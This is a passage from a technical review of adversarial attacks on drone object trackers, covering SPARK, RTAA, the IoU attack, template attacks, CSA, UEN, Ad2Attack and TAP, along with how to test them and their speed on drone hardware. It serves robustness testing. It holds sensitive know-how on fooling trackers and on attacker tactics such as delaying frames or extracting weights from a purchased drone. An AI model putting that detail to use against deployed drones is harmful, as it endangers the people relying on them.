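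Average scores also depend on the length of the video. A tracker that permanently loses its target after 100 frames scores at most 44% on an average-length sequence in DTB70, but at most 11% on an average-length sequence in UAV123.

Time to failure measures this directly. Liang and colleagues point to it informally when they describe an earlier "onset of drift" under their attack, with examples from single videos, but they do not turn it into a score. One workable definition is the time from the start of the attack, in frame $t_0$, to the first frame of an unbroken run of $k$ frames without any overlap:

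$$T_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{f}\,\min\{\,t - t_0 \;:\; t \ge t_0,\; o_t = o_{t+1} = \dots = o_{t+k-1} = 0\,\},$$

where $f$ is the frame rate. With $k = 30$ at 30 frames per second, the tracker has failed if it misses the target completely for one second. A shorter run would count brief errors from which trackers often recover, especially with small cars, where a shift of 15 pixels is enough to remove all overlap.

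Some sequences will end before the tracker fails. Leaving them out or counting the end of the video as a failure would make a robust tracker look worse than it is. It is better to report the share of sequences in which the tracker still holds the target after 1, 5 and 10 seconds, counting only sequences at least that long. The same figures are needed without an attack for comparison, since trackers also fail without one. Occlusion needs separate treatment, because 20 of the 50 UAVDT sequences include a large occlusion, and a tracker cannot follow a car while a bridge hides it. WebUAV-3M marks the frames in which the target is absent, so they are easier to exclude.

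Even this measure somewhat overstates how well a tracker recovers, because in a recorded video the pilot kept the target in the picture whatever the tracker later output. On a drone that steers by its tracker's output, a wrong box turns the camera away and may take the target out of the frame for good. A tester who needs to know how the drone behaves will have to use a simulator or fly a real drone.

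### Points and percentages

Ad2Attack reduced the precision of SiamRPN++, averaged over three benchmarks, from 0.784 to 0.527. That is a loss of about 26 percentage points, or about 33% of the original score. Papers use either kind of figure without saying which.

The Ad2Attack paper reports both relative losses and losses in points. For SiamRPN++ on UAVTrack112, its table of averages gives relative losses of 32.67% in precision and 39.33% in success, but its text gives losses of 25.8% and 21.9%. The figures in the text are much closer to the average losses in points, 25.7 and 22.9, than to the relative ones, so their percent signs almost certainly stand for points. Liang and colleagues give relative losses, including a 14.7% loss in precision for Ad2Attack against AVTrack on DTB70. The 14.7% is not comparable with the 25.8%, because one is relative and the other is almost certainly in points,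 and the trackers and videos also differ. In points, the loss on AVTrack is 12.4.

The same drop in score is also a larger relative loss when the clean score is low. A tracker that falls from 0.40 to 0.20 has lost 50%, and one that falls from 0.80 to 0.55 has lost 31%, although the second lost more frames. The simplest remedy is to print the clean and attacked scores side by side, so that readers can work out both the absolute and the relative loss.

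### Controls

An attack has to do more damage than random noise of the same size. In Liang and colleagues' tests on AVTrack, noise lowered precision by only 2 points on DTB70, so nearly all the damage from a strong attack there comes from the computed pattern. The noise control matters more on UAVDT, where noise alone lowered precision from 82.1% to 76.3%. DFA, the weakest attack in that comparison, lowered it to 71.9%, so noise accounts for more than half of that drop.

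Random noise used as a control should match the attack's typical strength as well as its maximum. Noise that varies evenly between −8 and +8 grey levels has a root-mean-square strength of about 4.6, while an attack that moves every pixel by the full 8 levels is nearly twice as strong. Shuffling the pixels of the attack's own perturbation gives a better control because it keeps every value and removes only the pattern.

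Budgets should also match between attacks. Liang and colleagues limited their own attack and ICAttack to 2.5%, but allowed the others 3.1%. This doesn't weaken their main claim, since their attack did the most damage with the smaller budget, but it makes the other attacks harder to compare. RTAA left AVTrack with 19.0% precision on DTB70 and ICAttack left it with 38.0%, but it is unclear how much of that gap comes from RTAA's larger budget, which was roughly 1.5 grey levels higher. Ad2Attack has no fixed limit per pixel, so a tester has to impose one, preferably while retraining, and should measure the largest change that reaches the tracker. Running each attack at several budgets, such as 2, 4 and 8 grey levels, is also a useful check. If the damage does not grow with the budget, something is probably wrong with the attack.

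The attack should be retrained for the tracker under test. CSA, designed for SiamRPN-type trackers, left SiamRPN++ with 49% to 56% of its original precision on the three benchmarks that Jia and colleagues used, but left SiamAPN with 94% to 96%. CSA was poorly suited to SiamAPN, which kept only 32% to 41% under Ad2Attack in the same tests. A denoising preprocessor placed in front of SiamAPN could therefore score 97% of the original precision against CSA after restoring almost nothing. Liang and colleagues avoided the problem by retraining every rival attack on AVTrack.

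An attack trained on one tracker is still worth testing separately on another, since a real attacker may not have the second tracker's weights, which are needed to retrain the attack.

Finally, the tester should rerun the clean, attacked and defended conditions on the same set-up instead of taking numbers from papers. Fu and colleagues report that Ad2Attack lowered SiamAPN's precision on UAVDT to 0.422. Jia and colleagues got 0.291 with the same attack, tracker and benchmark, although the two papers' clean scores agreed to within 0.002. That 13-point gap is larger than many claimed improvements. Small benchmarks add uncertainty. If every sequence counts equally, one UAVDT sequence going from fully tracked to fully lost changes the score by 2 points. Comparing conditions sequence by sequence, and estimating the uncertainty by resampling whole sequences, shows whether a difference depends on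 two or three videos.

### Which trackers to test

SiamRPN++ belongs in the test because much of the evidence depends on it. Fu and colleagues trained Ad2Attack against it, and Jia and colleagues trained their denoising preprocessor with it before trying the preprocessor on two other Siamese trackers, SiamAPN and SiamMask. A tester who cannot reproduce the published results on SiamRPN++ has probably made a mistake in the set-up, and it is better to find that out before testing other trackers.

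SiamRPN++ dates from 2019, and few people would now choose it for a small drone. A defence that works on it may not work on a transformer tracker. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that part of their training objective would need a new design for transformer trackers that predict the corners of the bounding box, and they leave this for future work.

AVTrack is currently the most convenient choice. Its speed has been measured on a Jetson, and Liang and colleagues have published its scores on all six benchmarks when clean, under random noise and under nine attacks, so a tester can check each step. The same paper gives clean and attacked scores for SGLATrack and LGTrack, but for only one attack. All three trackers skip layers, which an attack may exploit. Adding a transformer that always runs the same layers would help to separate a weakness of layer skipping from a weakness of transformers in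 general. MixFormerV2-B is one candidate. Zhang and colleagues list it at 165 frames per second on their hardware, but a tester would have to measure its speed on the drone's own computer.

If the drone already has a tracker, that is the first one to test. If its weights are not available, the tester can compute attacks on the other trackers and run them on the drone's own. The result shows how well those attacks transfer, but not how robust the tracker would be against an attacker who had a copy of it.

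## Attacks computed frame by frame, and attacks on the first image

In 2020, several groups published attacks that compute a new perturbation for each video. Most perturb every frame while the tracker runs, but one alters only the template, the first image of the target. Trackers are harder to attack this way than photo classifiers because the tracker has already processed earlier frames and later ones have not arrived. The target can also be anything the user draws a box around, which makes it difficult to prepare a pattern in advance.

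### SPARK

Guo, Xie and colleagues, in *SPARK* (2020), attack trackers of the SiamRPN family, which score many candidate boxes in each frame and report the best one. Let $y^*$ be the score of the box that the tracker picks on the clean frame. The attack uses the tracker's gradient to lower

$$f = y^{*} - \max_{i:\ \text{no overlap}} y_i,$$

where the maximum runs over the candidates that do not overlap the clean box at all. Once $f$ falls below zero, one of those candidates has the highest score and the tracker jumps to it.

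Guo and colleagues first computed each frame's perturbation from scratch, using ten steps of BIM, an attack that repeats the FGSM step. On OTB100, a set of 100 general videos, this moved the tracker's box to the attacker's chosen position in 69.6% of frames, but it took 326 milliseconds per frame and changed each pixel by 5.9 grey levels on average.

SPARK instead starts from the previous frame's perturbation and adds a small correction, $E_t = E_{t-1} + d_t$. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the old perturbation is already close to a good one and two gradient steps are usually enough. Every 30 frames, the attack discards the accumulated perturbation and starts again with ten steps. It averages 2.25 steps and 62 milliseconds per frame.

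The attack perturbs only the search region, not the whole frame, mainly to save time. It also limits the perturbation in space with a penalty, $\lambda \lVert \Gamma \rVert_{2,1}$, where $\Gamma$ collects the corrections since the last restart. This norm is the sum of the lengths of groups of corrections, so minimising it favours leaving most groups at zero over spreading small changes everywhere. The corrections do become sparser from frame to frame, but Guo and colleagues kept $\lambda$ fixed at 0.00001, so their tests do not separate the effect of the penalty from that of the good starting point. The average change on OTB100 was 1 to 1.7 grey levels, but this does not show how large the change to a single pixel could be.

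In the targeted version, the attacker prescribes a path for the box, and the maximum in $f$ is then taken over candidates centred on the prescribed point. This version is more worrying on a drone that steers by its tracker, because the camera might follow the attacker's path. Guo and colleagues tested it with paths that moved by random offsets of 1 to 10 pixels per frame, and counted a success when the box's centre was within 20 pixels of the prescribed point. On UAV123, SPARK succeeded in 54.8% of frames against SiamRPN++ with AlexNet, a small backbone.

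On OTB100, SPARK reaches 74.6% against the same tracker in the paper's main results, compared with 38.8% for BIM with the same number of steps. An earlier comparison in the paper lists 78.9% for SPARK, but that figure and the perturbation size beside it were probably copied from the untargeted results, which they match exactly.

The attack was much weaker on deeper networks. Without a prescribed path, it cut precision on OTB100 by 78.9 points for the AlexNet version but only 29.8 for the ResNet-50 version, slightly less than a simpler iterative attack did. Perturbations that Guo and colleagues computed on one backbone and applied to another lowered precision by only 2.0 to 16.1 points. The attacker therefore needs the right weights, but not necessarily the rest of the tracker's state. The AlexNet version still lost 71.0 points when the attack guessed the template by taking the detected object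 nearest the centre of the first frame. It lost 67.7 when the attack used boxes from its own copy of the tracker instead of those from the tracker under attack.

For SPARK's present strength on drone video, the best evidence is the 2025 retest by Jia, Li and colleagues, who used it to test their denoising preprocessor. These are the precision scores without the preprocessor:

| Tracker | UAVTrack112, clean → attacked | UAV123, clean → attacked | UAVDT, clean → attacked |
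|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ | 0.815 → 0.405 | 0.790 → 0.578 | 0.821 → 0.307 |
| SiamAPN | 0.812 → 0.240 | 0.765 → 0.337 | 0.708 → 0.161 |
| SiamMask | 0.794 → 0.304 | 0.790 → 0.484 | 0.803 → 0.182 |

On UAVDT, SPARK did more damage to all three trackers than any of the other three attacks in the retest. Against SiamRPN++ on UAV123, it did the least, so testing only on UAV123 would underrate it. The small vehicles in UAVDT may partly explain the difference, but the original tests are inconclusive. In those tests, the rival attacks gained most on low-resolution videos, the only ones where SPARK had no clear lead.

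### RTAA and its false labels

RTAA, also from 2020, attacks both of the tracker's outputs. Jia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Object Tracking against Adversarial Attacks*, describe its current form. (The first author is Shuai Jia, who also led the work on the IoU attack. Mengjie Jia led the work on the denoising preprocessor.)

The attack borrows the loss that developers use to train a tracker. It first labels each candidate box as target or background, according to its overlap with the last reported box, and notes the correct position and size. It then makes a false set of labels by swapping target and background and by shifting and rescaling the box at random. With $p_c$ and $p_r$ for the correct classification and regression labels and $p_c^*$ and $p_r^*$ for the false ones, the attack computes

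$$\mathcal{L}_{adv} = \sum_{n} \big[\mathcal{L}_c(p_c) - \mathcal{L}_c(p_c^*)\big] + \lambda \big[\mathcal{L}_r(p_r) - \mathcal{L}_r(p_r^*)\big]$$

over all candidates $n$. Raising this quantity makes the correct labels fit the tracker's output worse and the false ones fit better. The paper speaks of minimising it, but the update rule adds the sign of the gradient and so increases it, as the attack requires.

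RTAA perturbs each frame in $M$ steps of size $\epsilon/M$, with $\epsilon$ set to 10 grey levels, starting from the perturbation computed for the previous frame. Read literally, the equations allow the previous perturbation and the new steps to add up to 20 levels, so a reimplementation should clip the total to $\epsilon$.

On UAV123, RTAA lowered the success score of SiamRPN++ from 0.606 to 0.043, while random noise lowered it only to 0.596. TransT, which uses a transformer to combine its features, fell from 0.679 to 0.170. Attacking the regression output did more damage than attacking the classification output, and attacking both did the most. Starting from the previous frame's perturbation also strengthened the attack.

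Jia, Ma and colleagues measured how quickly the tracker failed, counting the target as lost after five consecutive frames with no overlap. On UAV123, the tracker took 87 frames on average to fail, just under three seconds at 30 frames per second.

RTAA also works on newer trackers. In tests by Liang and colleagues, it cut AVTrack's precision on DTB70 from 84.3% to 19.0% with a budget of 8 grey levels instead of the original 10. The attack transfers unevenly between trackers. On UAV123, perturbations computed on SiamRPN++ lowered the success score of SiamCAR, another Siamese tracker, from 0.621 to 0.227, but lowered that of TransT, a transformer tracker, only to 0.551. For a drone with a transformer tracker, the published RTAA figures are based on an attacker who has that tracker's weights.

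### The IoU attack, which needs only the boxes

Jia, Song and colleagues (2021), in *IoU Attack*, do without weights and gradients. For each frame, their attack proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the tracker on the clean frame and records the box. It also makes a version of the frame with heavy random noise, on which the tracker does badly.
2. It generates several random changes of equal strength and runs the tracker on each altered copy.
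3. It scores each resulting box by a weighted average of two overlaps, one with the clean box in this frame and one with the clean box in the previous frame, and keeps the change with the lowest score.
4. It moves the image a small step towards the heavily noisy version and returns to step 2, until the score is low enough or the perturbation has reached its limit.

The attack starts each new frame with part of the final perturbation from the previous frame. It also reduces the overlap with the previous frame's box, because trackers expect a target to move little between frames and have more trouble recovering when the predicted box leaves the old position as well.

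On VOT2018, a benchmark that restarts the tracker whenever it loses the target, SiamRPN++ failed 51 times on clean video, 78 times with random noise and 250 times under the attack. Because of the restarts, its average overlap while tracking hardly changed (0.602 to 0.568). On OTB100, without restarts, Jia, Ma and colleagues found that the attack lowered the precision of SiamRPN++ from 0.905 to 0.644. RTAA, which uses the tracker's weights, lowered it to 0.033.

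The IoU attack doesn't need the tracker's weights, but it has to run the tracker many times on the same frame, and a drone in flight produces only one box per frame. In practice, the attacker therefore needs a second copy of the drone's tracking software that accepts repeated images. Buying the same model of drone might provide one, and might also let the attacker extract the weights and use a stronger attack.

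### Attacks on the template alone

An attacker can also alter only the first image. *One-shot Adversarial Attacks on Visual Tracking with Dual Attention* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) presents such an attack on Siamese trackers, which compute the template's features once, at the start, and compare them with every later search region. If those features are wrong, every similarity map in the video is wrong too, even though the later frames are clean. The attack needs no further computation after the first frame. A denoising preprocessor that cleans only the search regions cannot stop it, because the perturbation is in the template.

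The attack changes template pixels by up to 16 grey levels, or 6.3% of the brightness range, about twice the limit in most attacks on the search region. It uses up to 100 gradient steps to reduce the sum of two losses, each with a weighting the paper calls attention.

The first loss concerns the scores of the candidate boxes in the first frame. It pushes down the 45 best and pushes up those ranked from 90 to 135. The lowest-ranked boxes would lead the tracker further astray, but most of them lie far from the centre, where the tracker's usual weighting would suppress them again. The attention term gives more weight to boxes near the best one:

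$$w_i = \frac{1}{a + b\tanh\big(c\,(d_i - d_1)\big)},$$

where $d_i - d_1$ is the distance of box $i$ from the top-ranked box. With the published settings ($a = 0.5$, $b = 1.5$, $c = 0.2$), the weight falls from 2 for the best box to 0.5 for distant ones, so the attack concentrates on the boxes most likely to be right.

The second loss pushes the template's features as far as possible from their clean values, whatever the search region contains. Its attention term has the same form but weights the feature channels, so that those with the strongest average response count up to twice as much as the weakest.

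On OTB100, the precision of SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50 fell from 91.4% to 33.7%, while random noise on the template lowered it only to 85.0%. The feature loss with its attention term lowered precision to 34.3% by itself, so adding the first loss lowered it by only another 0.6 points. Without the attention terms, the two losses together lowered it to 37.5%. The precision of SiamMask, which also learns to outline the target pixel by pixel, fell from 83.7% to 65.0%.

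Jiang and Yin (2023), in *Attention-Enhanced One-Shot Attack against Single Object Tracking*, adapted the idea to drone footage. They kept a feature loss and a confidence loss with attention terms and added two more. One makes the tracker attend to the background around the target, which fills most of the template. The other penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels so that the image looks more natural. The attack again optimises one perturbation per video. Precision fell as follows:

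| Tracker | Clean (%) | Attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN | 79.3 | 25.6 |
| DaSiamRPN | 78.7 | 39.2 |
| SiamRPN++ (AlexNet) | 77.4 | 42.6 |
| SiamRPN++ (ResNet-50) | 79.8 | 54.7 |
| SiamRPN++ (MobileNet) | 79.3 | 57.4 |

The extra losses probably don't make the attack much stronger. On SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50, the best single loss already left only 57.4%, and using all four lowered that by another 2.7 points. The comparison covers two general-purpose attacks, FGSM and C&W, but not the 2020 one-shot attack, which did more damage to the same type of tracker, though on different videos (OTB100). A tester with time for only one template attack could reasonably start with the 2020 version and run it on drone video.

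### When the target turns

A template perturbation should lose some of its effect as the target's appearance changes. The attacker optimises it against the first frame, so the confidence loss is tuned to the boxes that compete there. When a car turns and shows its side, the features in the search region change and different boxes compete. The feature loss should be less affected because it does not depend on the search region. However, the clean template also matches a turned car less well, so it takes less to make the tracker fail.

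Jiang and Yin's scores for individual difficulties suggest that the limit is real but modest. On videos with a change of viewpoint, precision fell from 77.5% to 39.9%, a loss of 37.6 points. The loss was 41.2 points with camera motion and 39.2 at low resolution, where precision ended lowest, at 25.8%. These categories overlap, so differences of two to four points between them prove little. Chen and colleagues noticed in example videos that their attack was stronger on SiamFC and SiamRPN when the target changed greatly in size, which is evidence against the limit.

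Chen and colleagues did not test trackers that update their template during the flight, but expected them to be easier to attack because the wrong information would corrupt each update. SPARK offers some support, as its perturbations took 37.1 points off an updating version of the ResNet-50 tracker and 29.8 off the fixed one. But SPARK alters every frame. After an attack on the first image alone, the later frames are clean, and an update from a frame in which the tracker is still following the target might reduce the damage. Anyone testing an updating tracker would need to measure this.

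### Too slow for a live drone, useful on recordings

SPARK takes 62 milliseconds per frame on average, nearly twice the 33 milliseconds between frames from a camera running at 30 frames per second. At the same time per step, the frames with ten steps would take about 280 milliseconds. Guo and colleagues chose the 30-frame interval to use a possible delay between the 29th and 30th frames, but a camera that delivers frames evenly has no extra delay there. RTAA is far slower, running at 4.6 frames per second against AVTrack and 1.7 against SiamRPN++ on a desktop graphics card.

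The attacker could hold each frame back until its perturbation is ready. At 4.6 frames per second, the tracker would receive only every sixth or seventh camera frame. A 15-pixel car that moves 6 pixels per camera frame would move about 39 pixels between the frames the tracker receives, which takes it outside the search region. The delay alone could make the tracker lose the car, so an attacker who can delay frames would not need a perturbation.

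Alternatively, the attacker could let frames pass and apply each perturbation to a later frame. Guo and colleagues computed a new perturbation every tenth frame and reused it in between, which still reached 53.7% success with BIM. However, they list an average of 4.6 steps per frame for that run, while ten steps on every tenth frame should average one, so the attack may have recomputed the perturbation more often than they describe.

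Using one fixed pattern for every frame avoids the delay. Jia, Ma and colleagues computed one in advance from 100 training videos and added it to each frame, which slowed SiamRPN++ only from 75.8 to 74.7 frames per second. The pattern lowered the success score on UAV123 to 0.409, compared with 0.043 for the slow version, and the tracker took an average of 507 frames, about 17 seconds, to lose the target. Perturbation generators are designed to do more damage at a similar speed.

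Slow attacks are still useful on recorded benchmarks because they adapt to each frame and need no training. To attack a tracker behind a denoising preprocessor, the tester can include the preprocessor in the gradient calculation, whereas a generator would need retraining. At the measured speeds, however, RTAA would need about an hour to attack AVTrack on the 15,750 frames of DTB70, and more than 18 hours to attack SiamRPN++ on UAV123. RTAA's results are also not an upper limit on the damage, since the attack by Liang and colleagues hurt AVTrack more.

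## Attacks by networks trained to produce perturbations

Perturbation generators avoid the delay of iterative attacks because the attacker trains them before the flight, using thousands of videos and the gradients of a tracker whose weights the attacker has. The generator doesn't need those weights during the attack, but it also gets no feedback to correct a pattern that fails on a particular frame. Its strength therefore depends on how well the training carries over to new scenes and, if the drone runs a tracker that the attacker doesn't have, to a different network.

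### CSA: lower the score, shrink the box

Yan, Wang and colleagues, in *Cooling-Shrinking Attack* (2020), trained a generator against SiamRPN++ with one loss for each of the tracker's output maps. The generator is a U-Net, a network that reduces an image in stages and then enlarges it again. For each training image, the tracker first processes the clean search region, and the attack marks the candidate boxes whose target probability is above a threshold. Over these $N$ candidates, the training minimises

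$$\mathcal{L}_C = \frac{1}{N}\sum \max(f^+ - f^-,\, m_c), \qquad \mathcal{L}_S = \frac{1}{N}\sum \big[\max(R_w, m_w) + \max(R_h, m_h)\big].$$

Here $f^+$ and $f^-$ are the tracker's scores for "target" and "background" on the altered image, so the cooling loss $\mathcal{L}_C$ makes the target look like background. $R_w$ and $R_h$ are the outputs that set the box's width and height, and the shrinking loss $\mathcal{L}_S$ pushes them down. SiamRPN-type trackers treat these outputs as logarithms, so a value of −1 shrinks a side to about 37% of the preset anchor's. The three margins $m_c$, $m_w$ and $m_h$ are all −5. Once a value falls below its margin, lowering it further doesn't reduce the loss, which stops the training from making the perturbation larger than necessary. A third loss penalises the difference between the clean and the altered image.

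The training videos come from GOT-10k, a general collection of more than 10,000 sequences covering over 500 object classes, so the generator learns to handle many kinds of target.

On OTB100, CSA lowered the precision of SiamRPN++ from 0.914 to 0.491. With the cooling loss alone, precision fell only to 0.690, so adding the shrinking loss accounted for almost half of the total drop. Shrinking the predicted box works well because it also makes the next search region too small. When Yan and colleagues altered only the template, the shrinking loss weakened the attack, and precision fell to 0.768 with it compared with 0.713 without it. They suggest that training struggles to balance a third objective when it can alter only one image.

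The perturbations are faint. In Yan and colleagues' example, CSA changed the pixels by about 1 grey level on average, mostly on the target itself. Random noise that lowered precision to a similar level, 0.542, changed them by 37 grey levels.

CSA's generator takes less than 9 milliseconds per frame on a desktop graphics card. SiamAPN runs about 5.5 times slower on a Jetson AGX Xavier than on a desktop card. A similar slowdown would bring CSA to about 50 milliseconds per frame, too slow for a camera running at 30 frames per second.

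### UEN: send the box to a corner

Chen, Fu and colleagues, a team that includes three of the researchers behind the 2020 attack on the template, introduced UEN in *A Unified Multi-Scenario Attacking Network for Visual Object Tracking* (2021). UEN steers the tracker towards the candidate boxes furthest from the target. It finds them using GIoU, an extension of the overlap measure that runs from −1 to 1. Ordinary overlap is 0 for all boxes that don't touch, whereas GIoU keeps falling as they move apart. The loss lowers the tracker's original top score and the scores of five candidates at the centre of the crop, and raises the scores of the five with the lowest GIoU, which lie in the crop's corners.

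UEN takes 2.25 milliseconds per frame on a data-centre graphics card. On UAV123, it lowered the precision of SiamRPN++ with a ResNet-50 backbone from 79.4% to 10.1%. BIM, the strongest iterative attack in the comparison, lowered it to 40.0% and took more than a second per frame. UEN looks far stronger than CSA, but it is allowed to change each pixel by up to 16 grey levels, twice the limit in most attacks on the search region.

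Chen and colleagues also trained a version that moves the box along a path chosen by the attacker. Against the same tracker on UAV123, the box's centre was within 15 pixels of the intended point in 66.5% of frames, but within 10 pixels in only 20.3%.

### Ad2Attack: shrink the crop and rebuild it

Fu and colleagues designed Ad2Attack for use against drone trackers. They argue that generators like CSA waste computation by processing the search region at full resolution. Their attack shrinks the search region, then enlarges it with a super-resolution network. Such networks normally add plausible detail to small images, but this one learns to add detail that misleads the tracker.

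The network enlarges the image in several levels, each of which doubles its width and height:

1. Convolutional layers extract features from the small image.
2. A further layer doubles the size of the feature maps, and from these the network computes a residual image, the pattern it will add.
3. The network doubles the size of the image itself by ordinary interpolation and adds the residual.
4. The enlarged image and the enlarged features go on to the next level.

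Each level starts with a residual spatial enhancement module, which weights some positions in the feature maps more heavily than others to concentrate the pattern on the target.

If the attack shrinks the search region by a factor of four, the first level processes about 64 × 64 pixels. CSA enlarges the search region to 512 × 512 before its generator processes it, so the generator processes about 64 times as many pixels.

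#### The three losses

The first is the score-reversal loss. Let $P_t$ and $P_b$ be the tracker's probabilities for target and background, with a superscript $a$ for the altered image and $c$ for the clean one. With $T$ for the positions that the tracker assigns to the target on the clean image and $B$ for those it assigns to the background, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{score} = \frac{\phi}{N}\Big[\big(P_t^{a} - P_t^{c}\big)_{T} + \big(P_b^{a} - P_b^{c}\big)_{B}\Big].$$

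Minimising this loss lowers the target probability where the target is and the background probability everywhere else, so the background starts to look like the target to the tracker. CSA's cooling loss only lowers the target probability where the target is.

The paper mistakenly defines the background area in this loss as the positions where the background probability is below $-\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a preset threshold. Probabilities can't be negative, so for any positive threshold this area is empty and the second half of the loss disappears. Anyone reimplementing the attack from the paper should instead select the positions with a high background probability.

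The second is the box-drift loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_{drift} = \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{T} \max(R_w + R_h,\, -5) \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{T} \min(R_x^2 + R_y^2,\, 10),$$

where $R_x$ and $R_y$ shift the centre of the box. The first term shrinks the box, as in CSA, but more gently, because the limit of −5 applies to the sum of the two outputs. If they share it equally, each side shrinks to about 8% of the anchor's. The second term rewards a shift of the centre in any direction, which CSA does not attempt. The reward stops growing at about 3.2 anchor widths, since $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$.

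The third loss penalises visible changes and equals 700 times the distance between the clean and altered crops. Fu and colleagues chose the weights ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 10$) so that the three losses have similar magnitudes. They trained the network against SiamRPN++ on GOT-10k, taking a search region from every tenth frame.

#### How many levels?

Fu and colleagues wanted to shrink small targets less than large ones, so that the rebuilt image would still look natural. Their paper sets the number of levels to

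$$N_{pl} = \left\lfloor \sqrt{255 \cdot \frac{h_s\, w_s}{H\, W}} \right\rfloor,$$

where $h_s \times w_s$ is the size of the search region in the previous camera frame, $H \times W$ is the size of the whole frame, and the brackets mean rounding down. The attack shrinks the crop by a factor of $2^{N_{pl}}$ and then applies that number of doubling levels.

For a square target in a frame of 1280 × 720 pixels, the search region is about four times as wide as the target, and the formula gives one level for every 15 pixels of the target's side:

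| Target (pixels) | Search region in the frame (pixels) | Value before rounding | Levels | Crop after shrinking (pixels) | Target after shrinking (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 12 | 48 × 48 | 0.80 | 0 | 255 × 255 | 64 |
| 40 × 40 | 161 × 161 | 2.67 | 2 | 64 × 64 | 16 |
| 100 × 100 | 402 × 402 | 6.68 | 6 | 4 × 4 | 1 |

Only the middle row makes sense. With 0 levels, the tracker receives a clean image, so the attack would have no effect on targets of 14 pixels or less. With 6 levels, the network would have to rebuild the whole scene from 16 pixels, and the result would look visibly different from the original. Reading $h_s \times w_s$ as the size of the target's box instead doesn't help, because every target of up to 60 pixels then gets 0 levels.

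The idea behind the formula is also doubtful. The tracker enlarges the search region around a 15-pixel car from only about 60 × 60 camera pixels, so shrinking the crop to 64 × 64 would lose almost no detail. A crop around a 100-pixel truck contains real detail at full resolution, and the formula destroys the most detail there.

The formula would also undermine the box-drift loss. A car 20 pixels wide gets one level, but if the attack shrinks the tracker's box to 14 pixels, the next frame gets none. The tracker then receives a clean image and has a chance to recover.

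The experiments probably did not follow the formula exactly. When Fu and colleagues shrank and enlarged clean search regions, SiamAPN's precision on UAVDT fell by only 1.6 points. If they had shrunk the regions for larger vehicles as much as the formula prescribes, the tracker should have lost many of those vehicles.

A tester can settle this by looking up how the public code sets the number of levels, and should log that number for every frame. The README, by Li, who co-developed the attack, lists a test script for SiamAPN and a single trained attack network. If the code applies the formula, limiting the result to between one and three levels would avoid both extremes, although the trained network may only work with the number of levels used in its training. The tester should also check that the tracker's input changes on small targets. Otherwise, a frame with 0 levels would count as evidence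 that the tracker, or a defence, withstood an attack.

#### Results on seven trackers

Fu and colleagues tested Ad2Attack on seven Siamese trackers and averaged the scores over UAV123, UAVDT and UAVTrack112:

| Tracker | Precision, clean → attacked | Relative loss | Success, clean → attacked | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ | 0.784 → 0.527 | 33% | 0.583 → 0.354 | 39% |
| SiamMask | 0.793 → 0.495 | 38% | 0.596 → 0.334 | 44% |
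| SiamAPN++ | 0.765 → 0.472 | 38% | 0.572 → 0.219 | 62% |
| HiFT | 0.723 → 0.391 | 46% | 0.543 → 0.263 | 52% |
| SiamAPN | 0.763 → 0.409 | 46% | 0.569 → 0.173 | 70% |
| SiamGAT | 0.795 → 0.338 | 57% | 0.611 → 0.185 | 70% |
| SiamCAR | 0.796 → 0.306 | 62% | 0.605 → 0.123 | 80% |

Success fell by a larger share than precision on every tracker, as one would expect from an attack that shrinks the box.

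The attack did the least damage to SiamRPN++, the tracker Fu and colleagues trained it against, although a perturbation normally does the most damage to the network it was computed on. Fu and colleagues explain the heavy damage to SiamCAR by its design, which finds the target's centre from a score map and a second map of how central each position is. Their loss functions disturb both maps. That may be right for SiamCAR, but it does not explain why all six trackers the attack was not trained against did worse than SiamRPN++.

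Another possibility is that a separate attack network was trained for each tracker. The paper describes training only against SiamRPN++, but the code's README lists "Ad^2Attack on other trackers", including SiamCAR, SiamGAT and HiFT, for a later release. That release could contain only test scripts, but if it contains separately trained attack networks, the table would be little evidence of transfer. Running the one released network on several trackers would test transfer directly.

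An ablation, a test that removes parts of the method one at a time, shows where the strength of the attack comes from. Fu and colleagues ran it with SiamAPN on UAVDT:

| Input to the tracker | Precision | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Clean search region | 0.710 | 0.516 |
| Shrunk and enlarged by interpolation | 0.694 | 0.503 |
| Ad2Attack without the spatial enhancement module | 0.664 | 0.406 |
| Complete Ad2Attack | 0.422 | 0.170 |

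The module accounts for 24 of the 29 points of lost precision, which is surprising for a component that only refines the features. Without it, the attack lowers precision only slightly more than blurring does, although it still cuts success by a fifth. The ablation does not compare the score-reversal and box-drift losses, which would be the most useful comparison for a tester. It also does not vary the number of levels.

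#### Speed on the Jetson

Fu and colleagues report that Ad2Attack reaches 72 frames per second, or about 14 milliseconds per frame, on a Jetson AGX Xavier "without a great reduction of the tracking speed". This figure probably covers the attack alone, because SiamAPN by itself needs about 28 milliseconds per frame on the same type of board. Running the attack and then the tracker would take about 42 milliseconds per frame, or 24 frames per second. The tracker would lose a third of its speed and fall behind a camera that delivers 30 frames per second.

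Running the attack on another computer would avoid this slowdown but would delay the images. Either way, Ad2Attack is much closer to live use than RTAA or SPARK.

### TAP: disturb the features

CSA, UEN and Ad2Attack all aim at the tracker's output maps. TAP is a feature-level attack and ignores those outputs. Nakka and Salzmann, in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (2021), train a generator to change what the middle layers of an image classifier compute. With $f_\ell(x)$ for the feature maps of the clean image $x$ at layer $\ell$, and $\hat{x}$ for the altered image, the training maximises

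$$\mathcal{L}_{feat} = \lVert f_\ell(x) - f_\ell(\hat{x}) \rVert_F^2,$$

the sum of the squared differences over all cells and channels. In their tests, no pixel changes by more than 10 grey levels.

They attacked the middle layers because these are the most similar across networks. The first layers respond to colours and edges, and disturbing them takes large changes to the image. The last layers respond to whole objects and depend heavily on the task, so an attack on them works on one network and fails on the next. The middle layers learn similar texture detectors even in networks built and trained for different purposes.

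In tests on classifiers, a generator trained against ResNet-152 changed the predicted class of 90.5% of images, on average, across four classifiers it had not been trained against. CDA, a generator that targets the classifier's output, reached 84.9%. The attack was much weaker when the generator was trained on chest X-rays.

Nakka and Salzmann also attacked an object detector, but they did not test trackers. Their idea still suits trackers well, because trackers' feature networks usually start from weights trained to classify images. If the search region's features change while the template's stay clean, the two no longer match at the target's position. The attack removes the peak in the similarity map without steering the box to a particular place, and the tracker picks whichever position then scores highest.

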